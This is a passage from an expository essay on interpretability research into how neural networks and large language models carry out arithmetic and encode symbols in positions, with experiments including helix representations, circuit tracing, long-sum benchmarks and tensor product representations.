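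The philosopher John Morrison thinks such successes are too rare to build a definition on. His *Algorithms for Neural Networks* (2024) argues that researchers have failed to find the right parts in the vast majority of networks, perhaps because they don't exist. Inputs and outputs aren't enough either, since doubling a number and adding two, 2*x* + 2, always gives the same output as adding one and doubling the result, 2(*x* + 1). Morrison proposes that a network implements an algorithm because of how quickly it learns other tasks.

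A network that implements 2*x* + 2 needs one adjustment to learn 4*x* + 2, replacing the first 2 with a 4, and two to learn 4*x* + 4. A network that implements 2(*x* + 1) needs two adjustments to learn 4*x* + 2, which is 4(*x* + ½), but only one to learn 4*x* + 4, which is 4(*x* + 1). A network that had memorised four answers would have to change all four for either task. Morrison trained two small networks with the same design but different starting weights on 2*x* + 2, then retrained them on six related tasks. One was faster at learning tasks such as 4*x* + 4 and 8*x* + 8, and the other at learning tasks such as 4*x* + 2 and 8*x* + 2. Morrison concludes that the first does not implement 2*x* + 2 but might implement 2(*x* + 1), and that the second does not implement 2(*x* + 1) but might implement 2*x* + 2.

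Clock and pizza networks are a good test for this proposal because researchers know so much about their parts. A fair comparison needs networks with the same design, as in Morrison's experiment, because wiring can prevent a network from learning a task whatever algorithm it uses. For example, the clock algorithm needs only two changes of sign to subtract, but a network with fixed attention can't learn subtraction. It first adds the coordinates of the two numbers, so it can't distinguish 8 − 3 from 3 − 8. Networks near the transition that Zhong and colleagues found would be suitable if some became clocks and others pizzas.

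A better task is to decide whether the two numbers are equal. In a pizza network, the midpoint is farthest from the centre when the numbers are equal, so the hidden layer already contains the answer and only the last layer has to change. An ideal clock network keeps only the total, so it can't distinguish 3 + 5 from 4 + 4. It would have to relearn an earlier step, which should take longer. But if Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the supposed clock networks have midpoints too and should learn the task about as fast as pizza networks. Learning speed could provide evidence in a dispute that studies of the networks' parts haven't settled.

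One difficulty with using the proposal as a definition for this network is deciding how to count adjustments. If the network has to learn *a* + *b* + 5 instead of *a* + *b*, someone who describes it as adding symbols would count one adjustment, while someone who describes it as five clocks would count five, because each clock has to turn by a different angle. We therefore can't count adjustments without first choosing a description of the network, which is what we wanted to find.

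The other difficulty is that learning speed depends on more than the network's present state. Morrison accepts that the algorithm a network implements will depend on its learning rule and training data, and argues that this is less objectionable than it seems. But suppose we copy the finished network of Nanda and colleagues and plan to retrain one copy with weight decay and the other without. The copies may learn new tasks at different speeds, so on Morrison's definition they could implement different algorithms, even though they respond identically to every sum and every intervention. It seems better to say that they add in the same way but would learn differently. *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, by Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters, presents learning speed as a way to identify an algorithm, and it can be used that way without accepting the definition.

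## Arithmetic in large language models

Unlike the networks that learned only clock arithmetic, a large language model learns to predict text from books, websites and computer code, and learns to add along the way. It can complete "36 + 59 =" with 95 without writing any steps, so the whole procedure has to run in its activations. Language models read and write text in units called tokens, and many treat a number such as 95 as a single token. Such a model produces both digits at once, whereas column addition finds the 5 before the 9.

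### Many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3) on arithmetic with numbers from 0 to 300. They used interchange interventions to find the parts of each model that matter, copying one part's activations from one prompt into another, such as from 21 + 17 into 226 − 68, and measuring how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention components copied the numbers and the operator to the last position in the text, and hidden units in the second half of the network turned them into an answer. About 200 units per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for this.

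Most of these units responded to a simple property of the problem. One was active whenever the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to an even first number, a result with a 5 in the tens place, or two equal numbers. Nikankin and colleagues call such rules heuristics. They matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important units for each operation to at least one heuristic.

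A few rules together can determine an answer that no single rule could. Suppose the result lies between 150 and 180, is even, and leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only 158, 168 and 178 remain, and a rule for results between 130 and 160 would leave only 158. In the model, each active unit slightly raises the right answer's score, and many such increases together make it the highest. Removing all the units for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems it covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and lowered accuracy on other problems by less.

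The problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong had more relevant units, on average, than those it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a lack of rules. However, the units added slightly less to the right answer's score on the problems it got wrong.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised sums. The evidence for these narrow rules is good, but it doesn't rule out an algorithm, because a single algorithm can also consist of many narrow contributions. In the pizza networks, each hidden unit supplied one thin rectangle under a curve, and nobody could have recognised from one unit alone that the units together were doubling an angle.

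### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for such an overall pattern in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, of which the models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent right. They found that the models store a number *a* roughly as nine quantities,

*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

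The number has a position on a line and on four circles. The circle with period 10 gives its last digit, and the one with period 2 shows whether it is even. A line and a circle together make a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole arrangement a generalised helix.

One test of whether GPT-J uses the helix was to run the model on a sum with the wrong first number and then replace that number's hidden state. Inserting the real state for the right number raised the right answer's score by up to 8.34. A state calculated from the helix raised it by up to 7.21, while one calculated from a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09.

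The line alone would not be accurate enough for addition, although it fits the stored numbers very well. If GPT-J added by moving along the line, it would get fewer than 20 per cent of sums with totals below 100 right, but it actually gets more than 80 per cent right. The circles tolerate larger errors, as they do in the clock networks.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with the clock algorithm, by rotating the helices for the two numbers into one for the total. In GPT-J, attention brings the two numbers together in layers 9 to 14, hidden units in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the total, and later layers turn it into an answer. The researchers have good evidence for the beginning and end of this process, but they could not isolate the trigonometry that would combine the two numbers in the middle. The helix for the total fitted Llama less well, and they think Llama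 probably uses a modified algorithm.

The two accounts are partly compatible. A unit that responds to totals ending in 5 could depend on the circle with period 10, and a unit that responds to a range could depend on the line or the largest circle. But one of Llama's subtraction units responds to multiples of 8, which fits none of the four periods. The helix seems to be a large part of what these models use, and the narrow rules seem to describe both how individual units use it and whatever it leaves out.

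The helix also helps explain GPT-J's mistakes. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7 per cent were 10 too low and 27.9 per cent were 10 too high. Suppose each of the four circles adds a cosine to an answer's score, as in a clock network with equal weights. The right answer then scores 4. An answer off by 1 scores only 1.12, but one off by 10 scores 3.81, because it has the same place as the right answer on three of the circles and is a tenth of a turn away on the fourth. An answer off by 100 would also score 4, so only the line can distinguish 95 from 195.

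### One sum on two paths

In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. *Circuit Tracing* presents their method, which replaces the model's layers of hidden units with easier-to-interpret substitutes trained to behave similarly. The trace therefore describes a simplified proxy, which could differ from the model on other inputs.

The trace has two main parallel paths. The approximate path combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 to give a total near 92. The exact path uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to give a total ending in 5. The model's answer is 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

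| | Column addition | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 | 6 and 9 give a total ending in 5 |
| Carry | pass 1 to the next column | no counterpart in the trace |
| First digit | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | the total is near 92 and ends in 5, so it is 95 |
| Order | one column after the other | both paths at once |

Column addition and the model's procedure both use a memorised table for adding single digits. Column addition connects the last digit to the first with a carry, while the model uses an estimate of the total. This estimate has to be within 5 of the correct total. An estimate of 92 gives 95, the closest number ending in 5, but an estimate of 89 would give 85.

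Someone who forgot to carry the 1 would also get 85, so the wrong answer alone doesn't show which procedure produced it. But a carry can only be missed in a sum that has one, so Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether sums with a carry were more common among GPT-J's answers that were 10 too low than elsewhere. The difference was not significant, so they rejected missed carries as the explanation and suspected the last stage, where answers 10 away from the right one also get high scores. An earlier result is consistent with this, since the supposed carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B made almost no difference to its sums.

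The "6 plus 9" feature on the exact path is more general than a memorised answer to 36 + 59. It behaves like one entry in an addition table, whatever the numbers represent. Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses it to predict the year, 1995, in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. When the Anthropic researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described column addition, including the carried 1. It had presumably learned this explanation from texts in which people explain addition. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence that it uses that method.

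### Different algorithms for different inputs

A network may also use one procedure for some sums and another for the rest. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small, an older language model with 12 layers, until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10. A network could calculate X + Y + Z by adding any two of the numbers first, or all three at once.

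In every layer, the researchers searched for a suitable rotation and then tested each possibility with interchange interventions. In the first four layers, they could find and exchange each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, they could exchange only the complete total. In the layers between, every hypothesis about a partial sum was right for some exchanges and wrong for others. The X + Y hypothesis did best, probably because GPT-2 can attend to X when it processes Y, but not to Z, which comes later.

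A score such as 70 per cent is hard to interpret because the hypothesis might be mostly right or completely misleading. Pîslar and colleagues therefore divide the 1,000 possible inputs into groups and assign a different candidate algorithm to each. Inputs that fit none of these go to a trivial algorithm that adds all three numbers in a single step, which is always accurate but doesn't explain the intermediate steps.

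This creates a trade-off between coverage, the share of inputs that get a non-trivial algorithm, and fidelity, the share of exchanges that turn out as the algorithm predicts. If 80 per cent fidelity is enough, a single candidate can cover every input. At 90 per cent or more, combinations of candidates cover more inputs than any of their members alone. Combinations had a large advantage in a second task, where GPT-2 evaluated 64 logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". At perfect fidelity, no single candidate covered more than half of the expressions, while two combinations covered 75 and 88 per cent.

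These combinations are less informative than their scores suggest, because the groups come from the results of the interventions. A program adds inputs to a group as long as exchanging states within the group succeeds often enough. The resulting description is mainly a record of which inputs each algorithm happens to fit. We can't use it to predict which algorithm the network would use for a new input, or what would happen if we exchanged states between inputs from different groups. It would be much more informative if the inputs in a group shared a property we could state in advance, such as a small first number.

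Larger models may use different algorithms for sums of different lengths. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) compares several models' accuracy on sums of different lengths with a formula that assumes one fixed procedure. The formula fitted two of the models but not Gemini Pro, whose accuracy varied erratically. When the prompt made Gemini Pro split the numbers into digits and write out the steps of a given procedure, the formula fitted it too. This suggests that Gemini Pro had been switching between procedures, though erratic accuracy is only indirect evidence of that.

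### Three readings of a breakdown

A model that adds familiar sums correctly but fails on longer or oddly worded ones may never have had the algorithm. It may instead use another procedure that gives the same answers on familiar sums. The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku show how this could happen. They are enough for two-digit numbers, but to add two five-digit numbers correctly using only these paths, a model would have to estimate a total near 100,000 to within 5.

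A second possibility is that the model implements the algorithm only for a limited range of inputs, as GPT-J may do. Its representations of numbers change sharply at 100 along their main direction of variation, so it seems to represent three-digit numbers differently, and the helix describes only smaller ones. Nikankin and colleagues found that GPT-J got only 23 per cent of sums right when they used numbers up to 300 and gave no instructions in the prompt.

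The third possibility is that the model does carry out the algorithm, but another process or a shortage of resources prevents it from giving the right answer. This is a failure of performance rather than competence. For example, a model might compute the right total but still answer wrongly because another tendency, such as repeating a number from the prompt, influences the output more strongly.

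All three possibilities could explain the same wrong answers, but they would lead to different results when we intervene on the internal variables that the algorithm requires.

| Reading | Exchanging values between familiar inputs | Values on inputs that fail | What corrects the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never there | does not work as predicted | none to find | only a different procedure |
| Limited range | works | missing or wrong | inserting the right value |
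| Defeated | works | right | removing the other process or adding resources |

The bracket-matching transformers partly fit the last row. Making their attention all-or-nothing slightly raised their accuracy on deeply nested strings, so insufficiently sharp attention explains some of the failures but not most.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used the values of internal variables to predict a model's mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. One task was the names task also used by Sutter and colleagues, in which an internal variable records whether the right name came first or second. They located this variable in Llama 3 8B Instruct using familiar texts. They then copied its value from an unfamiliar text into runs on familiar texts that the model had answered correctly. If the answers changed as expected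 from the algorithm, they concluded that the model had computed the variable properly and predicted that its answer to the unfamiliar text was right.

The model got 98 per cent of the familiar texts right, but only 83 per cent when the names were in another language and 71 per cent when the texts were worded differently. Huang and colleagues predicted whether the model's answers were right, and scored the predictions by how often a right answer ranked above a wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. For names in another language, their method scored 0.997, while the model's own confidence in its answers scored at most 0.767. In another task, the model judged whether a price lay between two limits. When the currency symbol was changed, their method scored 0.856 and the model's confidence at most 0.631. Across five tasks, their method was the best in eight of ten unfamiliar settings.

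In the names task, wrong answers nearly always came with a missing or wrong internal value. This favours the limited-range reading over the one in which the model finds the right position and something later overrides it, though interference at an earlier stage could still have corrupted the value itself. Huang and colleagues also found that some variables in early layers strongly affected the answer but hardly predicted mistakes. They suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not its answer is right. When the answer is wrong in such cases, the first steps of the algorithm succeed and a later one fails, so different readings can be right about different steps.

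None of the five tasks was addition, and Kantamneni and Tegmark ran their replacement experiments only on sums that the models got right. But the same kind of test would work on GPT-J's mistakes. Suppose GPT-J answers 85 to 36 + 59 but correctly answers 95 to 40 + 55. We could copy the helix for the total from the second run into the first. If the answer changed to 95, GPT-J had computed the wrong total. If it stayed at 85, the error would come from something else that the later layers use, which is closer to what Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect.

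### Long sums in 2026

The best models of 2025 still failed on long sums. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and give only the answer, though some of the models may have reasoned in hidden text first. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and most models made some mistakes at 20 digits.

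Two kinds of mistake accounted for 63 to 92 per cent of those three models' errors. In one, the model shifted one of the numbers by a few places before adding. In the other, it carried when a column came to 9 or failed to carry when a column came to 10. Bie and colleagues call these columns close carries, and errors were far more common there than in columns with totals further from the boundary between 9 and 10. With a memorised addition table, 5 + 5 should be no harder to look up than 8 + 7, but a procedure that estimates the size of a total would be least reliable at this boundary. The pattern therefore looks more like Claude 3.5 Haiku's approximate path than like column addition.

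The carrying errors were largely independent, so a model that gets each close carry wrong with probability *p* gets a sum with *n* close carries right with probability of about (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. With random digits, about 19 per cent of columns are close carries. A model with *p* = 0.01 would get about 83 per cent of 100-digit sums right and about 15 per cent of 1,000-digit sums.

By late 2026, such failures occurred on much longer numbers. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave ten language models 220 problems: sums of numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. The models could write up to 32,768 tokens per problem, which left room for written steps. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. These three got every product right and made errors only on the 40 sums of numbers with 300 or 1,000 digits. Those sums have 26,000 columns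 in total, so if each of GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers began with a single slip, it slipped about once in 8,700 columns. Its wrong answers were complete and looked just like the right ones. Five open-weight models got between 149 and 199 right, and mostly failed by running out of tokens.

In the study by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short program to calculate the sum. The program does the addition, so the network only has to recognise that it needs a sum and pass on the numbers. The remaining errors occurred when the model didn't use the program or copied the result wrongly.

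Small models that answer without written steps still do badly at arithmetic after ordinary training, but a transformer's design doesn't make this inevitable. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote an addition procedure directly into the weights of two small language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The agent could run them only on numbers with up to 12 digits. In each of ten sessions, the modified model then got all 3,000 test sums right, with numbers of up to 30 digits and no written steps, though a perfect score on random sums doesn't prove that it adds correctly in every case. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model and a copy trained on the same practice material became less accurate as the numbers got longer. As in the contest for tiny adding networks, training did not find weights that add correctly, even though such weights exist.

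### Steps on paper

Written steps make addition easier because the text can store the intermediate results. To continue a written column addition, a model needs only the next two digits and the carry, which have 200 possible combinations however long the numbers are.

Mohsenvand built an adder that is exact for numbers of any length. A small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, receives an image of three worksheet cells, which contain two digits and a carry. It outputs a digit, the next carry and the next operation. An ordinary program writes these on the worksheet and gives the model an image of the next three cells. The model receives no other input, so its output depends only on those cells. Addition has 242 possible inputs, counting those in which one or both digits are blank. There are 2,446 across all the operations, which include multiplication and division.

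Mohsenvand proves that if the model is right on every view, it is right on every problem, whatever its length, provided the surrounding program is correct. The model passed 12 of the 2,446 views before training and all of them afterward. The trained model scored the correct output at least 3.02 higher than any other, so changing each score by less than 1.51 would not change any answer. The system also solved all 220 problems in the comparison.

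The guarantee disappears if the model can also see its earlier steps, as it can when it writes its reasoning as ordinary text. Mohsenvand proves that no finite set of tests is then enough, by constructing networks that pass any given set and fail later. Such a network contains a correct table of steps and one attention component that favours a wrong answer. In a simple case, the right answer leads by *R*, and after *n* steps the attention component adds

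4*Rn*/(305 + *n*)

to the wrong answer's score. After 100 steps this is 0.988*R*, so the network is still right. After 102 steps it is 1.002*R*, and the network makes a mistake. Someone who tested it on every problem with up to 100 steps would find nothing wrong. The proof doesn't show that real language models contain anything like this, and an analysis of a model's weights might rule it out where tests can't.

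Written steps, then, move only part of the algorithm from the network to the text. Mohsenvand's system needs three parts to implement column addition. The network contains the table for a single column, the sheet stores the digits and carries, and the program lines up the numbers and moves from column to column. A language model that writes out its own steps has no such program, so the network must also find the right digits each time. The shifted numbers that Bie and colleagues observed are failures to find the right digits, and a network with a perfect table for single columns could still produce them.

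Editing the written steps is also a simple way to test whether a model follows them. Suppose a model has written that 6 + 9 is 15 and that it carries 1, and we change the 1 to 0 before it continues. If the model is following the written procedure, it should add the next digits, 3 and 5, and get 8. If it still writes 9, it has either detected the change or obtained the digit in some other way, perhaps directly from the original question. In Mohsenvand's system the edited carry has to take effect, because the model's input contains nothing that would contradict it.

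People also rely on paper for long sums, and still make mistakes. The 2026 essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* argues that people find formal symbol manipulation difficult, learn it by using external symbols, and internalise only an approximation of it. As evidence, it cites students who struggle to apply rules they have learned and professional mathematicians who publish faulty proofs. On this view, a language model that makes a mistake in a long calculation is in much the same position as a person.

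Only some of GPT-5's mistakes resemble those of a person doing column addition. If someone forgets a carry in a long sum, we still say they were doing column addition, because their other steps follow the procedure and the slip could have happened in almost any column. GPT-5's errors resemble such slips in that they are independent from one carry to the next, but they are also concentrated in columns that add up to 9 or 10, which such slips are not. GPT-5 was also noticeably more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. It reads digits in groups of three from the left, so other lengths leave an incomplete group at the end. A theory of GPT-5 that includes how it reads numbers would lead us to expect this difference in accuracy, but the theory that it does column addition would not.

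## Lists and sentences encoded as symbols in positions

Most work with symbols depends on their order. For example, 4 − 7 is not equal to 7 − 4, and "cats chase dogs" means something different from "dogs chase cats". To handle such expressions correctly, a network has to keep track of which symbol is in which position using only vectors, which are lists of activations. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) found in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that one short equation closely describes many of these vectors. The study, in which Smolensky took part, presents the results as evidence for his limitivism, the view that networks approach symbol systems in some limit but implement them only approximately.

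### Combining words with positions

Adding the vectors for the words in a phrase loses their order. If the vector for "boat" is (1, 2) and the vector for "house" is (3, 1), the sum is (4, 3) for both "boat house" and "house boat". Smolensky's tensor product representation, from around 1990, solves this by giving each position a vector too. For example, the first position could be (1, 1) and the second (1, −1). To put a word in a position, we multiply every number in the word's vector by every number in the position's vector, which gives a vector of four products. We then add the two resulting vectors.

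| | "boat house" | "house boat" |
|---|---|---|
| First word | boat: 1, 1, 2, 2 | house: 3, 3, 1, 1 |
| Second word | house: 3, −3, 1, −1 | boat: 1, −1, 2, −2 |
| Sum | 4, −2, 3, 1 | 4, 2, 3, −1 |

The two phrases now have different vectors, and we can recover the words from them. The vector for "boat house" consists of the pairs (4, −2) and (3, 1). Half the sum of each pair gives 1 and 2, the vector for "boat", and half the difference gives 3 and 1, the vector for "house". Recovery is exact as long as no position's vector is a weighted sum of the others.

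McCoy and colleagues use a slightly more general form,

vector = *W*(Σ *f* ⊗ *r*) + *b*,

where *f* is a symbol's vector, *r* is its position's vector, and ⊗ stands for multiplying every number in one by every number in the other. *W* mixes the resulting numbers by weighted sums, and *b* adds a constant to each. The mixing lets the equation produce vectors of any length. It also makes the pattern hard for a person to see, though a network can easily undo it. A position can be a place in a list, but it can also be a grammatical role such as "subject".

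Few ways of turning lists into vectors satisfy this equation. If positions are numbered from the left, for example, replacing Q with V at the start of a list must change the vector by the same amount whatever letters follow. Most conceivable networks would not fit the equation well, so a good fit is informative.

### Replacing a network's vectors

To test the equation, McCoy and colleagues trained ten small recurrent networks to reverse lists of up to six letters. In each network, an encoder turns the list into a single vector, and a decoder produces the reversed list from that vector. All ten networks reversed every test list correctly. The researchers then adjusted the equation's letter vectors, position vectors, *W* and *b* until its vectors were as close as possible to the encoder's. Finally, they gave the decoder the equation's vectors in place of the encoder's and checked whether it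 still produced the right list.

In the worst of the ten networks, the decoder got all but one of the 5,000 test lists right (99.98 per cent). This accuracy required positions counted from both ends, such as "second from the left and third from the right". Counting only from the right worked nearly as well, which makes sense for a network that writes the last letter first, but counting only from the left worked badly. The equation also did worse when it identified each letter's position by the two neighbouring letters, although this gave it 729 positions instead of 21, so its success isn't just due to having many adjustable numbers.

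The researchers repeated the test with four types of network and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and taking letters alternately from its two ends. The lowest average was 97.3 per cent, for transformers that had to reverse a list from a single vector. The other eleven combinations averaged more than 99 per cent. The fit was worse in networks that sorted letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order does not matter. The best choice of positions for these networks gave averages between 87.1 and 97.9 per cent, depending on their type.

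The equation can preserve a network's behaviour without matching its vectors exactly. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) fitted it to similar small networks and found that it accounted for 93.9 per cent of the variation in the networks' vectors. When given the equation's vectors, the decoders still got 99.97 per cent of lists right.

### Full stops and whole prompts

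In large language models, which don't compress a sentence into one vector as these encoders do, the vector for a full stop can still contain information about all the words before it. McCoy and colleagues studied full stops in seven models, including GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B. For each model, they trained a separate decoder to write out the preceding sentence or list from the full stop's vector. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoders were always right with both the models' own vectors and those from the equation. For lists of three to five nouns, they were usually right more than 85 per cent of the time with the models' vectors, and about as often with the equation's.

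These experiments show that the full stops contain information about order, but not that the language models use it. To test whether a model does, the researchers replaced GPT-OSS-20b's own vectors with vectors computed from the equation. They did this in every layer, for the part of the prompt that varied from one problem to the next. The six tasks were arithmetic such as 7 + −6 × 3, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three ways of rewriting sentences, such as turning them into the passive. The positions were specific to each task, such as "second letter in list *x*" or "adjective describing the object". When GPT-OSS answered using the substituted vectors, its accuracy changed by at most 2.36 percentage points on any task, with the largest change in arithmetic.

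This measure counts correct answers rather than agreement with the original model. The difference matters for syllogisms because GPT-OSS gets only 76 per cent of them right. A substitute with the same accuracy could make entirely different mistakes and agree with the original on 52 per cent of problems. A good description should also reproduce a network's errors, as the bracket-matching networks showed.

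Because the equation is a sum, researchers can also change one part of a vector without changing the rest. For example, they took "The economists stopped the polite tourists", subtracted the contribution of "polite" as an adjective describing the object, and added its contribution as an adjective describing the subject. GPT-OSS responded as if the sentence were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". In −2 + 3 × −4, changing the 3 to an 8 in this way changed the answer from −14 to −34. The researchers calculated these changes from the equation, whereas an interchange intervention would copy the new state from another run. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate on GPT-OSS was 90.3 per cent.

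McCoy and colleagues tested whether such edits change a word's grammatical position or only its place in the sentence, such as from fifth to eighth. They used pairs of edits that move an adjective between the same two places but between different grammatical positions. If only the places mattered, each edit would work equally well on the other's sentence. In most cases the wrong edit almost never worked, but with relative clauses in one task it worked up to 61 per cent of the time. GPT-OSS's positions seem to be mainly grammatical but to depend partly on word order.

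Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) found the same structure in a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello (*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*). They treated the 64 squares as positions and the contents of each square as symbols, and could read the board from the network's vectors with 99 per cent accuracy. When they edited a square, the network predicted the legal moves for the altered board with almost no errors.

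### Unfamiliar combinations

A good fit doesn't prove that a network combines symbols with positions systematically. The network might have one vector for "cats as subject" and an unrelated one for "cats as object". With enough adjustable numbers, the equation can fit these separate vectors too. McCoy and colleagues showed that it closely fitted an encoder that had an unrelated random vector for every pair of a letter and a position.

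They therefore left out some pairs, such as C in third place, when fitting the equation, then tested it on lists containing those pairs. If the network's vectors for different pairs were unrelated, the fitted equation would contain no information about the missing ones. At best, the decoder could position the letters from familiar pairs correctly and arrange the rest at random. Three letters can fill three places in six ways, so it would be right one time in six. The encoder with random vectors failed this test, while an encoder built from the equation passed.

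Most of the trained networks did much better than this kind of guessing would. The main exceptions were the ordinary transformers that took letters alternately from the two ends of a list, the first layer of some language models, and GPT-OSS on arithmetic. For problems with two unfamiliar pairs, the formula for guessing gives 50 per cent. In the runs used to choose the settings, which had two such pairs per problem, the equation scored 43 per cent in arithmetic and between 94 and 100 per cent in the other five tasks.

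These scores depend on a penalty for using more dimensions than the equation needs. In tests on full stops in three language models, the equation scored 0 per cent on unfamiliar combinations without the penalty and 86 to 90 per cent with it. The penalty seems legitimate because it only makes storing every pair separately harder, and cannot create a regularity that the network's vectors don't have.

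The weak result for arithmetic may be due to too little data. The equation was fitted on only seven of the ten digits, which may be too few to estimate how each place in the problem changes a digit's vector. The program task, by comparison, had 26 letters. But GPT-OSS may also store a number differently depending on whether it is about to multiply or add it. Until someone finds out which explanation is right, the close fit on familiar problems is not evidence that GPT-OSS has a systematic code for arithmetic, even though arithmetic has the clearest symbolic algorithms of the six tasks.

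The unfamiliar pairs in these tests were left out when the equation was fitted, but they had appeared in the networks' training data. A network's code might therefore be systematic only for combinations it was trained on. McCoy and colleagues suggest that this would explain why networks with systematic codes often fail on new combinations. In an earlier study by Kim and Linzen, for instance, networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was the object. In such a case, the symbolic description would be a domain-limited match.

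### A copy that works better than the original

The full-stop experiments also included more complicated sentences, such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer". The decoder reproduced 71 per cent of these sentences word for word from the vectors in GPT-OSS's middle layer. It reproduced 96 per cent from the equation's vectors, although it had been trained only on GPT-OSS's.

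McCoy and colleagues infer that the decoder had learned to rely on symbols in positions, because it did so well with vectors that contained nothing else. It could have learned this only from the real vectors, so the structure must in some sense be present in them. But the decoder made more mistakes with the real vectors, so they must realise the structure imperfectly, as limitivism predicts.

The difference looks larger than it is because one wrong word makes the whole sentence count as wrong. If a sentence has ten words and the errors are independent, decoding 71 per cent of sentences correctly with the real vectors means decoding 96.6 per cent of words correctly, or about one error in 30 words. Decoding 96 per cent of sentences correctly with the equation's vectors means decoding 99.6 per cent of words correctly, or about one error in 250.

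The improvement could come simply from removing noise, because fitting the equation averages over many sentences that have the same word in the same position. Similarly, a speech recogniser trained on noisy recordings might do better on clean ones. This explanation is consistent with McCoy and colleagues' claim that the real vectors contain a clear signal, but it gives no reason to think that the network approaches that signal in any limit.

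"Noise" is also a slightly misleading word for the deviations, because a language model computes essentially the same vector every time it reads the same sentence. The deviations must therefore depend on the sentence in ways that the equation leaves out, such as the joint effect of two words. Zhang and McCoy studied sentences that varied only in their subject, verb and object. In three language models, the equation accounted for more than 60 per cent of the variation in the full stops' vectors. The rest must depend on particular combinations of words or on details that the fit missed. In models designed to represent whole texts as single vectors, the equation accounted for more than 90 per cent.

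Another explanation is that the experimenters supplied some of the missing information by giving the equation the actual words and their positions. Suppose a model stores an adjective with strength 1 in three sentences out of four and loses it in the fourth. The best-fitting equation gives the adjective a strength of 0.75 every time. A decoder that writes the adjective whenever its strength is above 0.5 is right 75 per cent of the time with the real vectors and 100 per cent of the time with the equation's vectors. The decoder learns from the model how the adjective is encoded, but in the fourth sentence the adjective itself comes from the experimenters.

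An experiment could distinguish these two explanations by using the fitted equation in reverse to read the words from a real vector, then building a new vector from those words alone. If the decoder still got 96 per cent of sentences right, the information was in the real vectors. If it fell back to 71 per cent, the experimenters had supplied it. Zhang and McCoy have done something like the first step, reversing the equation to identify subjects, verbs and objects about as well as classifiers trained for the purpose. However, their sentences were simple, and the decoders of McCoy and colleagues already made no mistakes on sentences of that kind.

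The score of 71 per cent also depends on the decoder, and a better one might recover more from the same vectors. All of these explanations are consistent with the existence of a code that pairs words with positions and that the decoder can read, but they make it uncertain whether a given sentence's vector contains a blurred version of the whole structure or has lost part of it.

### Are the deviations useful?

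Deviations that make a sentence harder to reconstruct may still be useful to the language model, because it is trained to predict what comes next, and verbatim recall only sometimes helps with that. For example, "doctor" and "patient" might together change the full stop's vector in a way that makes "hospital" more likely. This change would count as an error in reconstructing the sentence, but it could help the model predict the text that follows.

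McCoy and colleagues leave open whether the deviations are noise, but they see important reasons to think the deviations give networks abilities a purely symbolic system would lack. Language has rules, but it also has exceptions and matters of degree, and deviations from exact symbols might let a network handle all of these together. The essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* similarly attributes the success of neural networks to their ability to learn both regular and irregular structure, as in the English past tense.

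Removing the deviations changed GPT-OSS's accuracy by at most 2.36 points, which is some evidence that they neither help nor harm it much. The model gets 24 per cent of its syllogisms wrong, so this small change suggests that most of those mistakes arise in later processing. By contrast, removing the deviations helped the modular-addition network and harmed the bracket-matching networks. But a simple program could solve all six of GPT-OSS's tasks perfectly, and useful deviations are least likely to show in such tasks. Removing the deviations while the model reads ordinary text would be a better test.

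### Storage without a procedure

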